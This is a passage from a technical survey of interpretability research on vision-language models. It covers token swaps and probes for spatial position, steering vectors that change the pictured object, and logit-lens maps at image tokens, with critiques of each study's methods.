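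Cui and colleagues moved tokens from a source image into a base image that was its mirror image. If the base shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, the source's right-hand tokens, which contain the red square, replace the base's left-hand tokens, and the source's left-hand tokens, which contain the blue square, replace the base's right-hand tokens. Each place in the sequence keeps its colour. But if the encoder has stored left and right in the vectors themselves, the red square's vectors still carry "right" and the blue square's still carry "left". The model should then name blue as the colour to the left of green.

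In Qwen2-VL-7B, swapping only the tokens of the two squares did not reliably change the answer. Swapping the full vertical strips around them did, both directly after the connector and in the language model up to about layer 23 of 28. This is good evidence that the language model gets left and right from the contents of the image tokens and not just from their order. Each strip has 48 tokens, compared with 4 for a square, and the two strips together cover two thirds of the image, so the result shows that the background matters but not how much of it is necessary.

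Cui and colleagues first saw the vertical strips with a probe trained on the squares' tokens to classify position as left, middle or right. The probe gave the background above and below each square the same label as the square. Position embeddings explain this simply in Gemma, whose encoder adds one to every patch at the input. The probe already found the strips there, before any attention. The background tokens hold their own horizontal coordinate, whether or not they encode anything about the squares. Qwen2-VL's encoder has no such embeddings, and its strips formed over the first five to ten layers.

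"Left" could mean a coordinate or a rank among the squares. To separate the two, Cui and colleagues shifted the whole row sideways, so that the last square in one image was where the first square was in the other. After a strip swap, the models gave substantial probability to both the coordinate-based and rank-based answers. The encoder evidently supplies both kinds of information, though in Gemma the swap had no effect when the squares were arranged vertically.

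To test whether the property matters, Cui and colleagues also replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the centre, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. This keeps the colours but removes the layout. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma, where guessing gives 33%. The remaining accuracy suggests that the models have a second source of information about order. After this edit, swapping only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2-VL-7B's language model now changed the answer. The encoder's signal had hidden this second source in the unedited model.

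An experimenter could easily misread the null results from two of the models. In Qwen3-VL, swapping the connector's output had no effect, but the same swap worked from layer 1 of the language model onwards. Qwen3-VL also feeds intermediate encoder states into the language model's early layers, and these states bypassed the first edit. In Pixtral, the swap worked only in layers 8 to 17, and Cui and colleagues conclude that Pixtral's language model works out the order itself. Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

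Cui and colleagues got the clearest result in Qwen2-VL-7B by copying the state of the question's last token from a source run to a base run. In one example, the base question asks about the first square, which is red, and the source question asks about the third square, which is black, in an image with other colours. When the state was copied at any layer up to 19, the model still answered "red". From layer 23, it answered "black", as in the source run. At layers 20 to 22, it answered "blue", the colour of the third square in the base image. Neither run gives that answer on its own, so the state at these layers must carry the square's position, which the model has not yet turned into a colour.

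### The test on photographs

Cui and colleagues then tried to correct the models' errors on questions about photographs from the COCO dataset, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. They added the probes' weight vectors, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$ between 1 and 15, to every image token. In their main result, this corrected 40% of Gemma's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, but these figures use the best $\alpha$ for each photograph, which can't be chosen without knowing the correct answer.

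| How the strength was chosen | Gemma, probe (%) | Gemma, random direction (%) | Qwen2-VL-2B, probe (%) | Qwen2-VL-2B, random direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each photograph | 40.2 | 9.6 | 54.5 | 13.1 |
| Best single value on the same errors | 26.8 | 7.7 | 42.6 | 13.1 |
| Best value on other errors | 24.2 | 11.3 | 34.6 | 17.3 |

(The last row combines the results for horizontal and vertical relations, with 62 errors for Gemma and 52 for Qwen2-VL-2B.)

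The probe directions still do better than random ones in the last row, but it is unclear why. The formula adds the same vector to every token, so the difference between a token on the left and one on the right stays the same, and it is hard to see how the edit could amplify the layout. A horizontal probe also corrected 33% of the vertical errors, almost as many as a vertical probe, although it classified vertical positions with only 60% accuracy. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared code for order, but a general shift in how the model answers would also explain it.

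The scoring can't rule out such a shift. The model sees each question twice, with the two options swapped the second time, and has to get both versions right. After the edit, Cui and colleagues reran only the versions the model had got wrong. If the edit merely reversed a preference for the first option, it would count as a correction even though the other version might now fail. They also tested the edit at one strength on the full set, where it broke about a third as many correct answers as a prompt to reason step by step did. Rerunning both versions of every question would give a better correction rate measurement.

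### Changing what the picture shows

Using the same vector for every token makes more sense for a property of the whole image. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) used such vectors to change the class of the pictured object in LLaVA-Next 7B, which connects a CLIP encoder to a language model through a two-layer MLP. They edited the image tokens inside the language model and did not change the encoder, so these experiments test how the language model uses the image.

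The researchers drew 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes, each with an original and a target class. For each pair, they averaged the image tokens' states over photographs of each class and subtracted the original's average from the target's. They added multiples of this difference to all image tokens at one layer and asked the model about a photograph of the original class. GPT-4o mini then rated how well the answers fitted the target class and how coherent they were, and human raters largely agreed with its ratings. The edits worked, especially in the earlier layers. As the edit grew stronger, the model described a photograph of a chicken among leaves as a roasted chicken on a bed of leaves and finally as a pizza on a wooden table.

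The example supports the claim that the edit swaps one class for another, since the experimenters named the new class in advance. It also shows that the vector carries more than the class, because the ground turned into a table, presumably since photographs of pizza often contain one. Rajaram and colleagues could rebuild the vectors from about 20 features of a sparse autoencoder with little loss of effect, so each vector probably combines several properties. Asking the model about the setting as well as the object would measure how much else the edit changes.

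Rajaram and colleagues also set all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the descriptions, but after layer 12 it hardly affected their coherence. They infer that the image information has moved to the text tokens by then. Accuracy would be a better measure than coherence, because a model without the image information can still write fluent sentences about something else. The weak effect of late steering supports their reading, but the layer by which the information has moved may depend on the model and the question. In Yoshida and colleagues' Qwen3-VL model, replacing image tokens at layer 18 still lowered the score on edge colours by 30.7 points.

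### Words at an image token

The logit lens is easier to interpret in these models than in a ViT classifier, because the language model has a full vocabulary. Applying its output matrix $U$ and then a softmax to the state $h_\ell(s)$ of image token $s$ after layer $\ell$ gives a probability $p(w \mid h_\ell(s))$ for every word $w$. The probabilities of "cat" at all image tokens form a map that is ideally highest where the cat is.

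Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, turn this readout into a training signal. In their experience the maps often fail in newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL, which they attribute to attention mixing image and text. They therefore add a loss that uses boxes drawn around the objects. If $B$ is the set of image tokens inside the box for the word $w$, and $\bar B$ the set outside it, the loss is

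$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{lens}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s \in B} \log p(w \mid h_L(s)) - \frac{1}{|\bar B|}\sum_{s \in \bar B} \log\big(1 - p(w \mid h_L(s))\big)$$

where $L$ is the last layer. During fine-tuning they add half of this loss to the usual loss for predicting the next word. For a token inside the box, its gradient pushes the state towards the row of $U$ for "cat". The box's corners usually show background, so the training also pushes some patches without any cat towards "cat".

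Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report sharper maps for LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, along with better scores for locating objects and avoiding invented ones. The training loss directly rewards sharper maps, so they are no more evidence about how the model answers than a high IIA is after interchange intervention training. The maps also show the image tokens' last-layer states, which can no longer influence any word of the answer. The training may well change the answers, though, because it alters weights that earlier layers and text tokens use.

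In earlier layers, a word that the logit lens reads from an image token is still weak evidence that the model uses that word. An image token affects the answer only when later layers attend to it, through the matrices that compute its keys and values. The model never uses the unembedding matrix $U$ at an image token to choose a word, so the direction that makes "cat" readable may not be one that attention passes on.

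Rajaram and colleagues tested whether changing the logit lens's output at LLaVA-Next's image tokens also changes the model's answers. They built steering vectors by subtracting one class name's row in $U$ from another's, which gives the direction that shifts the lens's output from one name to the other. Adding these vectors to the image tokens steered the answers no better than adding random vectors, while the differences between averaged images worked well. The word the lens assigns to a patch can therefore change without changing what LLaVA-Next says about the image.

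A patch map would need the same kind of test before it could count as explaining an answer. The experimenter could rank the patches of a lemon at a middle layer by the lens's probability for "lemon". If the map explains the answer, replacing the states of the high-scoring patches with those of a lime should change the answer more often than replacing the same number of low-scoring patches of the same lemon.
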